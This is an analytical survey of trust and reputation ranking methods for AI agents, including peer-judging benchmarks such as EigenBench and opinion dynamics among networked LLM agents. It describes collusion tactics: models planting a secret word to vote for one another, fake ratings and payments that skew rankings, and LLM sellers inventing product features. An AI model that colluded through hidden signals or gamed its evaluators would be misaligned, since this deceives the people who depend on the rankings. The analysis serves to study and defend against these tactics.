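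TraceRank divides by the total a service receives, whereas PageRank divides by the total an endorser gives out. A service's score therefore depends on the average of its payers' scores, so one reputable customer raises it as much as fifty equally reputable ones would. Averaging also lets a rival lower a service's score by paying it. If each of the 50 traders made one recent payment of $100, the background-check service's total, F(i), would be about 231. A one-cent payment adds about 0.01 to that total, so 23,200 such payments from unknown wallets would halve the service's score, at a cost of $232. Shi and Joo report no tests of TraceRank.

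### Ratings

Raters state directly how much they trust an agent, which the other records only imply. But anyone with an account may be able to post a rating, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a false one costs a few cents at most on the public registry ERC-8004. Even honest ratings are limited by what the rater can notice.

Buyers can't rely on sellers' own descriptions instead. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure the models invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, despite instructions to be honest. The platform in this market never learns which features are real. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and each round it reduces a seller's reputation by

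c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 0.075, forgives the level of complaints that an honest seller would get by mistake. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as a seller with none.

Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints. The steeper penalty compensates for this effect, whose size they chose rather than measured. If the effect is real, complaints are the weakest evidence about the agents at the top of the ranking, which also have the most customers to mislead.

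### Usage and competence in two matrices

AgentRank-UC, the method in *Internet 3.0*, starts from delegated tasks but builds two sets of arrows from them. For each caller, each agent it uses and each type of task, let N be the number of calls and S the number of successes, with older calls counting for less. The estimated success rate is

p̂ = (a + S)/(a + b + N)

The constants a and b keep one lucky result from producing a rate of 100 per cent. The next step computes a utility u, which rises with ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) and with reported quality, and falls with delay, cost and risk. The two edge weights are

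usage = N

competence = N × ln(1 + eᵘ)

After adding up the weights over task types and scaling each caller's totals to sum to 1, the method has a usage matrix P and a competence matrix Q. It then solves two separate PageRank equations and multiplies the results:

x = αxP + (1 − α)v

y = βyQ + (1 − β)w

r(i) is proportional to x(i)ᵖ × y(i)¹⁻ᵖ

The distributions v and w supply the restart trust. The exponent p, which is unrelated to the success rate, sets the balance between competence and usage. Only competence counts when p is 0, and only usage counts when p is 1. At 0.5, an agent with 0.16 for usage and 0.01 for competence scores the same as one with 0.04 for both, whereas a plain average would put the first well ahead.

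The competence matrix also partly reflects usage, because its weights include N. In the simplest case, a and b equal 1 and u equals ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). If a caller gets 50 successes from 100 calls to one agent and 10 successes from 10 calls to another, the competence weights are 69 and 25, so the agent that failed half the time receives nearly three times as much competence trust.

Another problem is that scaling gives all of B's competence trust to C in the three-agent network, however badly C performs, because B uses only C. A failed job lowers the weight before scaling but can never make it zero or negative.

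*Internet 3.0* tests the method only on simulated data. The main simulation has 100 agents, three types of task and 40 periods of 200 calls each. Some agents are popular but mediocre, with a success rate of about 55 per cent, while others are excellent at one or two tasks but little known. Callers choose by popularity and a rough estimate of competence, and after five periods they also use the published ranking. In a 36-period test of collusion, five to ten mediocre agents call one another heavily. The results below are averages over the three tasks.

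| Ranking method | Share of total score held by colluders | Average competence of the ten highest-ranked other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Competence alone | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Plain success rate | 0.07 | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC improves on usage alone, but the simple success rate (successes divided by calls) beats it on both measures in every task. An agent's chance of success in the simulation doesn't depend on who calls it, so pooling everyone's results is a good way to estimate competence. *Internet 3.0* acknowledges this and argues that real records would be sparser and less honest. That may well be true, but the colluders in the test only inflate their call counts. They don't report false successes, which would distort both the success rate and the competence matrix. Weighting reporters by their standing is useful when some are more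 reliable than others, but the test doesn't include that case.

### Getting the direction right

In both AgentRank-UC equations, trust flows from the caller to the agent it calls. *The Trust Fabric* shows how easily a formula can reverse this. It uses an ordinary trust matrix W, with entries w(i,j). With s for the column of scores and e for the base trust, its printed equation is

s = αWs + (1 − α)e

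The entry of Ws for agent i is the sum of w(i,j)s(j) over the agents j that i trusts. So i gets an average of the scores of the agents it trusts, regardless of who trusts i.

With an even base, every agent then gets the same score. Suppose each agent in a network of three has a score of 1/3. Any weighted average of these scores is also 1/3, and 0.85 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 1/3, so these scores solve the equation. The equation has only one solution when α is below 1, so each agent scores 1/3 whatever the agents' records contain.

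With an uneven base, the printed equation ranks the agents, but in the wrong order. If C gets all the base trust, the scores are C 0.45, B 0.38 and A 0.36. B ranks above A because B trusts only C, while A also trusts B. Any agent could raise its score by declaring complete trust in C. Using the transpose of W, which swaps its rows and columns, gives C 0.45, A 0.38 and B 0.16.

The paper's formula for the local score has the same fault, because it averages the trust an agent gives instead of the trust it receives. In the three-agent network, A would score 0.5 and the other two agents 1 each, only because A divides its trust between two agents.

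### Getting private interactions reported

Any crawler can read the links on a public web page, but usually only the two agents involved in a job have records of it. Somebody therefore has to collect reports from agents, and the reports they submit may not be typical.

Dellarocas and Wood (2006) measured this problem among human traders in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, using 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68 per cent of the auctions, and 99 per cent of it was positive. They modelled who commented, in what order and who stayed silent, and estimated that only 79 per cent of buyers were satisfied. About 20 per cent were mildly dissatisfied, and these traders were less likely to comment, especially if the other side had already praised them. Dellarocas and Wood recommend publishing the number of transactions without feedback, because silence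 is itself evidence. AgentRank-UC treats a missing report as no interaction, so it records nothing when an unhappy client stays silent.

*Internet 3.0* proposes a reporting protocol, DOVIS, to collect the data. Every hour or day, each caller files a signed summary for each agent and type of task it used. The summary gives the number of calls and successes, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. It doesn't include prompts or answers. The agent that did the work can confirm the number of calls. The marketplace can give regular reporters slightly more visibility or lower fees, to discourage agents from using others' reports without filing their own. It also audits 1 to 5 per cent of caller, agent and task combinations in each period and reduces the influence of callers it catches misreporting.

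A signature proves who filed a report but doesn't show that the report is true. Audits that compare call counts or logged identifiers can expose an invented job, but not a poor translation that the client recorded as a success. Even if an audit always exposed a false report, auditing 1 per cent of reports would deter lying only if the penalty were more than 100 times the gain. The simulations generate reports automatically, so they don't test whether the audits and rewards would work.

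If a platform can check some reports, it can give more weight to reporters that have been right before. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tests this idea on reports of bad behaviour. A reporter with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is enough for one report to trigger a check. Two valid reports for every false one keep the reputation at 2/3 or higher indefinitely, so an agent can offset its lies with easy true reports. Counting each false report three times raises the requirement to six valid reports per false one. The reputation of an agent that lies half the time then settles at 0.25, and under any fixed penalty it eventually stops falling. The paper's remedy is to penalize each false report more than the last, so that a reporter who keeps mixing true and false reports keeps losing reputation.

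Peer prediction is designed for cases where nobody can check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised a way to pay raters according to how well each one's report predicts another's. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying while the others are honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models with the reward

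ln Pr(other report, given this one) − ln Pr(other report)

Suppose the second client of a new translator has a 60 per cent chance of reporting good work. That chance rises to 80 per cent if the first client had a good experience and falls to 30 per cent if it had a bad one. A first client with a good experience has an expected reward of 0.09 if it reports truthfully and −0.44 if it reports a bad experience.

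The basic guarantee requires everyone to agree on these probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately the best policy when beliefs differ, if there are many varied participants and many varied models making the predictions. Their experiments tested answers to questions in 85 subject areas but did not test agents' reports on one another's work. The guarantee also assumes that raters care only about the reward, so an agent that would gain more from raising a friend's rank than from reporting accurately still has a reason to lie.

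## Ranking models by having them judge one another

Records of real dealings between agents are scarce and easy to distort. A researcher who controls the agents can create cleaner records by giving them all the same prompts and having each judge the others' answers. *EigenBench*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses this method to rank language models by how well they live up to a chosen set of values, such as kindness, for which no answer key exists.

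### From paired answers to scores

The method needs a group of N models, a list of criteria called a constitution, and a set of scenarios, mostly questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. The models act as both contestants and judges. The constitution for kindness has eight criteria, and under one of them, the judge should prefer the answer that seems to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern".

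For each comparison, two models answer the same scenario and a judge chooses between their answers. The two models aren't told the criteria or that their answers will be judged, and the judge is given the criteria but not the names of the models that wrote the answers. In an example from the *EigenBench* conference talk, the question was how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3's answer was a joke about humanity tripping over its own shoelaces, Grok 4's was milder, and Claude 4 Sonnet, as judge, chose Grok 4's as the more compassionate. The random draw of judges can include either of the two models that answered, so a model may judge its own answer, and it could favour its own style even with the names hidden.

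The judge first writes a reflection on each answer separately. It then reads both answers with the reflections and, for each criterion, picks the first, the second or a tie. It repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If it picks a different answer the second time, both choices count as ties. This precaution matters because some models favour an answer because of its position. GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42 per cent of pairs without the reflections and in 24 per cent with them.

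The next step turns these choices into numbers with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer strengths from wins and losses. If judge i sees strengths s(i,j) and s(i,k) in two contestants, the odds that it prefers j to k are s(i,j) to s(i,k). The strengths come from two lists of numbers: u(i) for how much judge i cares about different aspects of the constitution, and v(j) for how strongly contestant j's answers show them:

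s(i,j) = exp(u(i) · v(j))

Nobody names these aspects in advance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged one another's kindness, and the fit placed the judges on a scale from secular to religious. The Martin Luther King persona ranked as the kindest, and the Lenin and Nietzsche personas as the least kind.

Each judge also has a number λ(i) for how readily it declares a tie. Its trust in contestant j is

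T(i,j) proportional to s(i,j) + ½λ(i) × the sum of √(s(i,j)s(i,k)) over all other contestants k

and its trust shares add up to 1. Suppose a judge with λ = 1 sees strengths of 4 and 1 in two contestants. The model predicts that the first wins four times in seven, ties twice and loses once. Splitting the ties evenly gives trust shares of 5/7 and 2/7.

The last step solves t = tT. No damping is necessary to get a single answer, because every judge gives every contestant at least a little trust. For readability, *EigenBench* converts the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess:

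Elo(j) = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t(j))

An average model gets 1500. The three-agent network's scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would become 1532, 1411 and 1532.

A footnote explains the scores by describing a process in which one model at a time serves as judge. The judge reads every model's answer to a scenario, picks the best, and hands the job to the model that wrote it. T(i,j) is the probability that judge i hands over to j, so t(j) is the share of time that j serves as judge in the long run. The job moves between models as the crawler did in the earlier calculation. In the kindness ranking of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 1551 means that it would be the judge about 17 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick's 1435 means about 9 per cent. The scores measure kindness only relative to the other models, so if all eight became crueller to the same degree, the average would still be 1500.

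### What changes the scores

The scores respond when somebody deliberately changes a model's values, as they should if they measure values. *EigenBench* compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8b in a group of six small models, using a constitution about being loving. The ordinary version came last with 1426. A version with the constitution in its prompt scored 1579, and one fine-tuned on the same constitution scored 1573.

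A larger test combined five models with five prompted personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The choice of model accounted for 21 per cent of the variance in the 25 scores, and *EigenBench* attributes the other 79 per cent to the persona. That 79 per cent is all the variation within each model, so it includes any tendency of a persona to affect one model more than another. For a buyer who wants a kind assistant, the prompt therefore probably matters more than the choice of model.

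Models' self-ratings are a poor substitute for peer rankings. When eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a 7 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the group, but their peers ranked Claude third and Grok sixth.

The constitution's wording had little effect on the scores. Five models each wrote a constitution from the same ten conservative principles, and the standard deviation of each contestant's score across the five versions was at most 16 points. No model appeared to gain an advantage under the version it wrote. The choice of scenarios had a larger effect. In a group of five models, Grok 4 scored 1468 for kindness on the Reddit questions and 1559 on prompts that volunteers wrote for a chatbot, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 1530 to 1460.

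A model's score also depends on which other models are in the group, because they judge it. With four models, Grok 4 led GPT 4.1 by 1501 to 1482. After Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, GPT 4.1 led by 1487 to 1478, although neither model had changed. The comparison keeps the average score of the original four fixed, so sharing the total among more models doesn't explain the reversal. The gaps are small, and among the original four, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first and DeepSeek v3 stayed last.

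More data reduces random error, though slowly. In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, halving the random error took roughly four times as much data. Each comparison can take five model calls: two for answers, two for reflections and one for the verdict.

### Seven human judges

Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, each judged the eight models' kindness on about 50 scenarios. *EigenBench* fitted trust shares to each person's choices and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences in their shares. This distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, which suggests that a model's judgments are about as close to a person's as another person's are.

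The first average is too low because it includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Leaving out those seven cases raises it to about 0.366. The models then look closer to the humans than the humans are to one another, but noise may partly explain this. Each person supplied only about 400 judgements, so a comparison of two people has random error on both sides. The test also considers judges individually, so it doesn't show that the final ranking matches the one people would produce together.

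The ranking itself can also include human judgements if people's trust shares serve as the restart distribution. With six models and two people, the scores from the models alone generally fell between those from the two people.

### Recovering a ranking without the answer key

There is no answer key for kindness, so *EigenBench* tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions, and each judge chose between two models' answers without being told which was right. Identical answers counted as a tie. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their true accuracy and 12 in the wrong order. This gives a Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, of (93 − 12)/105 = 0.77. A random order would score about 0.

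That is a good result for a method that uses no correct answers. But the models' accuracy ranged from 31 to 84 per cent, and most of the success came from telling weak models from strong ones. Nine of the 12 errors were among the eight most accurate models.

| Model | Accuracy | True rank | Rank by peers | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 1 | 3 | 0.0737 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 2 | 2 | 0.0756 |
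| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 3 | 8 | 0.0681 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 4 | 1 | 0.0758 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 5 | 4 | 0.0735 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.4% | 6 | 6 | 0.0706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 7 | 9 | 0.0679 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.0717 |

Within these eight, tau is only about 0.36. People usually consult a ranking to choose between leading models, and this one would help them much less than they would expect from the overall figure.

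Two Qwen models take the first two places, although Grok 3 Mini is the most accurate by more than six points. This may be because models from the same family share training data and reason in similar ways, so they tend to rate the same answers highly. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and its results give mixed evidence for it. Kimi K2, the only model from its family, drops five places, and three of the four Llama models rise by one or two. But DeepSeek V3, also the only model from its family, keeps its true rank, as does a third Qwen model. In the kindness test, adding Claude 3.5 Haiku raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score, but adding Sonnet lowered Haiku's.

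Chance may explain some of it, since Grok 3 Mini is only about 5 Elo points behind the leader. The design also limits how much an outstanding model can gain. When Grok 3 Mini is right but most judges accept the same wrong answer, it loses trust. In a related finding, the five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models as judges in many languages, agreed with one another more than with humans.

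### Does a better model make a better judge?

The calculation gives more weight to a kinder model's judgments of kindness, on the premise that models with a trait are better at recognising it. *EigenBench* calls this premise a "key insight" in the conference talk, but a footnote in the paper suggests that while kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, plain-spoken models may be no better at recognising plain speaking.

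The GPQA test can't show whether the method works for values. A model that knows the answer to a chemistry question can recognise it in another model's response, so answering and judging are nearly the same task. Being kind and recognising kindness are less alike. A blunt model might quickly spot false sympathy that fools a warm, agreeable one.

Other studies mostly support the premise for questions with right answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that bigger models were generally more accurate at both answering and judging. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a positive correlation between the two abilities on all its datasets, but cautioned that stronger models may simply be better at everything. Even then, the premise could be useful for a ranking, because the score would still pick out good judges.

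The evidence on values is less encouraging, because models that behave safely can still be poor judges of safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared how safely models behaved with how well they judged the safety of others' responses. GPT-oss-20b was very safe but judged safety badly on one dataset, and Llama-70b showed the reverse on another. A ranking that weighted judges by their own safety would give too much weight to GPT-oss-20b's judgments on the first dataset and too little to Llama-70b's on the second.

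In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), twelve models write passages that describe subjects such as a bacterium and a mountain climber in the same sentence pattern, then rate the factual accuracy of one another's passages. Each model gets separate scores for writing and judging, much as HITS separates authorities from hubs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of facts but the fifth-best writer. Claude Opus 4.1 was the second-best writer, but its factual judging score was less than half of Gemini's. Nordfors concludes that the strongest writers were middling judges, which contradicts the premise of EigenTrust-style scoring on factual matters.

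That conclusion holds only among the best writers. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the published writing and factual judging scores is about 0.85, because the weakest writers are also very poor judges. Among the six best writers, it is about zero. The judging scores are also unstable, and one model's fell from 4.68 to 0.01 between the first run and the third. Still, the pattern resembles the GPQA result. A model's own performance helps identify judges that deserve little weight, but it is little help in finding the best judge among several strong models.

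Nordfors objects to any weighting of judges by agreement on matters of taste. Judges of beauty may agree because they share a convention, whereas competent judges of fact agree because they each recognize the truth. If they do share a convention, the most conventional judge gets the most weight. Judgments of kindness probably fall somewhere between judgments of fact and judgments of beauty.

### Comparison with a plain average

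If the premise is doubtful, the obvious alternative is to weight every judge equally. *EigenBench* doesn't report how that would change its rankings, although the first step of its calculation produces this plain average because all scores start equal. Only the later steps reweight the judges.

The published scores show little reweighting. In the GPQA test, the eigenvector gives each of the 15 judges between 4.8 and 7.6 per cent of the total weight, compared with 6.7 per cent under equal weighting. It moves only 4.5 per cent of the total from weaker judges to stronger ones. In the kindness ranking of eight models, it moves about 10 per cent. If the judges' trust in a model ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, a 10 per cent shift could change that model's score by at most 0.01, or about 13 Elo points for an average model. This could reorder Kimi K2, GPT 4.1 and Grok 4, which are within 9 points of one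 another, but it couldn't move Llama 4 Maverick from last place to first.

The eigenvector can therefore have had little effect, good or bad, on the results of these tests. It matters more when judges disagree sharply and some score far above others, as in the three-agent network, where it brought A level with C.

There is better evidence that weighting judges can help if the weights come from how they judge. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness γ for each judge. If two contestants' quality scores are x and y, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

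1/(1 + exp(−γ(x − y)))

When two contestants are one point apart in quality, the sharpest judge (γ = 3.5) prefers the better one 97 per cent of the time. The least sharp (γ = 0.05) does so 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The fit estimates the judges' sharpness and the contestants' quality together, without an answer key. It gives more weight to judges whose choices closely follow the overall ranking, whether or not they can write good answers themselves.

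On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, against 0.970 for equal weights. The gap was larger in a second test with six poor judges and two good ones (0.92 against 0.83), but that test favoured the weighted method because it compared both rankings with the weighted method's own ranking from the full data. Xu and colleagues also assume that judges make independent errors. If most judges shared a bias, the method would count that bias as skill.

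*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) compared eigenvector methods with a plain Bradley–Terry model for ranking scientific papers from a language model's pairwise preferences. Plain Bradley–Terry performed best overall, ahead of PageRank, HITS, Katz and eigenvector centrality. This shows that recursive methods aren't always better at combining comparisons. It doesn't test whether good contestants make good judges, because the papers being ranked didn't judge one another.

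### Models with a secret signal

A group of models could get around the anonymous judging by putting a signal in their answers and voting for any answer that contains it. *EigenBench* calls this the "greenbeard effect", after an idea in evolutionary biology about organisms that favour others with the same visible mark.

The test began with three ordinary personas on GPT 4.1 Mini: neutral, corporate and Taoist. The researchers then added up to five "greenbeards", personas instructed to use the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers containing it. The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The ordinary personas' scores barely changed, even when they were outnumbered, but the plot measures those scores relative to the average of the three. The result therefore shows that the greenbeards had little effect on how the ordinary personas ranked against one another,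 but not that the ordinary personas were safe from being overtaken by greenbeards.

The greenbeards didn't always follow their instructions. *EigenBench* expects that with a more forceful prompt they would dominate once they were a majority. The equations imply that they wouldn't need one. Suppose three honest judges can't tell five models apart and give each 20 per cent of their trust, while two greenbeards give 95 per cent of theirs to greenbeards. Let x be the greenbeards' combined score. The trust flowing into their group must equal the trust flowing out:

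0.4(1 − x) = 0.05x

The solution is x = 0.89, so the greenbeards get 89 per cent of the score. A plain average of the five judges would give them 62 per cent, which is already too much. The eigenvector makes the problem worse because each dishonest vote increases the weight of the next one. If the greenbeards were perfectly loyal, they would become a closed group and take the entire score.

### Choosing the best answer

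Peer judgement can also rank individual answers. If a group of models can pick out the best answer to a hard physics question, the user who asked it may not care which model is best on average. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), models score one another's answers to select the best one. Each judge reads the answers in overlapping groups of three, forwards and backwards, and so scores every answer six times. The method then averages these scores.

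*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with reputations that build up over time. Each node in its network runs a language model, which answers the question and then compares random pairs of the other nodes' answers, up to three times as many pairs as there are answers. The node has to explain each choice in 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments). A Bradley–Terry model combines the choices, and the answer with the highest strength wins.

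Each choice counts in proportion to the reputation of the node that made it. If two nodes with a reputation of 0.9 prefer one answer and three with 0.4 prefer another, the first answer wins by 1.8 to 1.2 despite having fewer supporters. The reputation is

R = α × ranking record + (1 − α) × answer record

The ranking record is the share of a node's comparisons that agreed with the final result, and the answer record is the share of rounds its answer won. Both give more weight to recent rounds. Reputations thus depend on results that depended on earlier reputations, so the scores are updated round by round rather than solved together in a single equation.

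Only one answer wins each round, so with 35 nodes the average answer record is about 0.03, while a ranking record can be anywhere up to 1. Unless α is very small, reputation mostly reflects how a node judges. Fortytwo therefore depends less than EigenTrust-style scoring on the assumption that good contestants are good judges. But its scoring rewards agreement with the group, so a node loses reputation when it is the only one to recognise the right answer. New nodes must pass tests before they join, so the system makes some use of known answers.

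Larin and colleagues tested a network of about 35 nodes running three open models: GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions, the network got 85.9 per cent right, compared with 68.7 per cent for a majority vote among the same models. Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as one about a hungry cat on a roof, lowered the network's accuracy by 0.12 points, while five leading single models of the time lost between 1.2 and about 11 points.

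According to the company's announcement (Fortytwo, 2025), the network outperformed models including Grok 4 on several tests, including GPQA Diamond. But in the paper, Grok 4 scored higher on the standard questions, with 87.7 per cent, and the network was ahead only when the questions contained the irrelevant remarks.

Reputation accounts for little of the gain. When Larin and colleagues removed the reputation weights, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 83.2 per cent, about three questions out of 198. (The paper gives the full system 84.9 per cent in this comparison and 85.9 elsewhere.) The unweighted version still beat the majority vote by more than 14 points. Removing the written explanations lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and running all the models at one temperature, the setting that controls how varied their answers are, lowered it by at least 9. Most of the benefit therefore came from having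 varied answers and comparing them carefully.

The method uses about 40 times the computation of a single answer, because it generates 35 answers and the comparisons take the equivalent of about 5 more. It also adds at least two to five seconds of delay. The extra computation and delay may be justified for a difficult scientific question, but hardly for a routine translation.

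## Influence in conversations between agents

Agents that work together read one another's messages and may change their answers as a result, unlike the judges in *EigenBench*, which never read one another's verdicts. A ranking by influence shows which agents' initial opinions count most towards the group's final opinion. The usual starting point is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) to describe how a panel of people might reach agreement.

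### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's model, each agent starts with a number, such as an estimate of how many days a translation will take. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers held by the agents it listens to. The weights never change. If x is the column of opinions and T the table of weights,

x(next round) = T x(this round)

The trust shares of the three-agent network can serve as shares of attention, so A listens equally to B and C, B only to C, and C only to A. Suppose A and C expect the job to take 10 days and B expects 40.

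| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

The opinions settle at 16, although the plain mean of the first estimates is 20. Weighting each first estimate by its holder's recursive score gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. Each round of averaging preserves this total, because it turns tx into tTx, and tT equals t. When all three agents hold the same opinion, it must therefore be 16. An agent's recursive score is thus its influence weight, the share of the final opinion that comes from its first estimate.

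Disagreement shrinks at the same rate as the error in the scores did. It halves about every ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of T. In this network, that is about every two rounds.

### Why influence isn't accuracy

The influence weights don't depend on which agents are right. If the agents' first estimates are correct on average and have independent errors with variance 1, the variance of the group's final error is the sum of the squared influence weights, 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.36. Equal weights would give 0.333, so the group's final estimate is slightly less accurate than a simple average of the first estimates.

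Neglecting an agent reduces accuracy more if that agent is the expert. If B's error variance is only 0.25, the group's is 0.33, and all three agents would be more accurate if they used B's estimate. The best weights, which are inversely proportional to the error variances, would give B two thirds of the influence and cut the group's variance to 0.167. The actual weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would be best only if B's variance were twice that of each of the others.

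The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), proved that as a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. The consensus's expected error depends on the sum of the squared weights, which lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so the sum and the largest weight approach zero together.

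Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, one of which is a hub, and each agent gives half its attention to its own opinion. The other 999 agents give their remaining half to the hub, and the hub divides its remaining half equally among them. The hub's influence weight is 0.5 however many agents join, so the group's error variance stays just above 0.25, about the same as for four agents with equal weights. The theorem also assumes independent errors, and agents built on the same model may well make the same errors.

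### Holding on to a first opinion

People seldom abandon their first opinion completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for this in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990) by mixing the first opinion back in at every round:

x(next round) = s T x(this round) + (1 − s) x(first round)

The susceptibility s is the weight an agent gives to the conversation. When s is 0.85 for all three agents, they no longer agree. A settles at 15.8, B at 18.7 and C at 14.9.

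The average of these is 16.4. Weighting the first estimates by PageRank scores, with a damping factor of 0.85 and an even restart, gives exactly the same average, because holding on to a first opinion affects the sum over chains in the same way as the restart. A damped ranking can therefore be read as the influence each agent has in a group where every member is slightly stubborn.

Susceptibility can also differ between agents. If B stays at 40 while A and C keep averaging, they end up at 40 too. B is then a closed group of one and has all the influence, whether or not it knows anything about translation.

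### Whether language models average

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested DeGroot's predictions on networks of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents spent 80 rounds discussing topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. The researchers prompted them to give 60 or 80 per cent of the weight to their own previous opinion and to split the rest equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored how strongly each message supported the topic.

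The groups usually came close to agreement, and disagreement halved about as fast as the second eigenvalue predicts. The influence weights were poor at predicting which opinion a group would settle on. The forecasts were typically off by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they put the final opinion in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, and the reverse happened with veganism.

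This suggests that the agents were drifting towards an opinion that the model already favoured. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added such an opinion, b, to the equation:

x(next round) = p T x(this round) + q x(first round) + r b

where p, q and r sum to 1. They fitted this and simpler versions to discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. The shared opinion b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Adding the first opinions on their own barely helped.

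The values fitted by Probine and colleagues imply that the agents had little influence to share. Averaging only mixes existing opinions, so the long-run outcome depends on the first opinions and b, in the ratio q to r. The agents' influence weights therefore add up to q/(q + r), rather than to 1 as in DeGroot's model, and this sum is at most 0.12 for any of the nine pairs of model and topic. A ranking of the 30 agents by influence would divide up at most 12% of the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that some of b may come from the prompts or from the way they scored the messages.

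Other work gives more support to the older equations. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes discussions among language-model agents well, although a model fitted to the early rounds predicts later ones less accurately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) kept each agent's belief as an explicit number outside the language model. Groups that averaged freely amplified the language model's bias and reached a confident but wrong consensus, while groups with a built-in pull towards their first opinions stayed close to the theoretical value. Probine and colleagues also reminded agents of their first opinions, but did so in the prompts and saw little effect, so the pull may need to be built into the calculation that updates beliefs.

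### Does it matter who talks to whom?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured single exchanges between two agents before looking at groups. An agent stated a probability for a claim, saw a peer's probability, and then stated its own again. Across eight small open models and 73,080 measurements, many of the new probabilities fell outside the range between the two original ones. When the two agents had disagreed substantially, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer's probability, depending on the model. Such a move amounts to giving the peer a negative weight, which a trust matrix can't contain.

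Dhayalkar then put 12 agents in a complete network, a ring, a star or a small-world network (mostly local links with a few long ones). Changing the type of network moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups running Qwen2.5 7B ended up giving false claims an average probability of 0.73, compared with 0.14 for groups running Llama 3.1 8B.

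The experiments do not fully support the paper's title. All the agents in a group ran the same model, so no group had a well-informed agent to place at the centre or edge of the star network. In simulations with 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average, but DeGroot's model does not predict that it would. In that model, connectivity determines how quickly a group agrees, which Yazici and colleagues also found.

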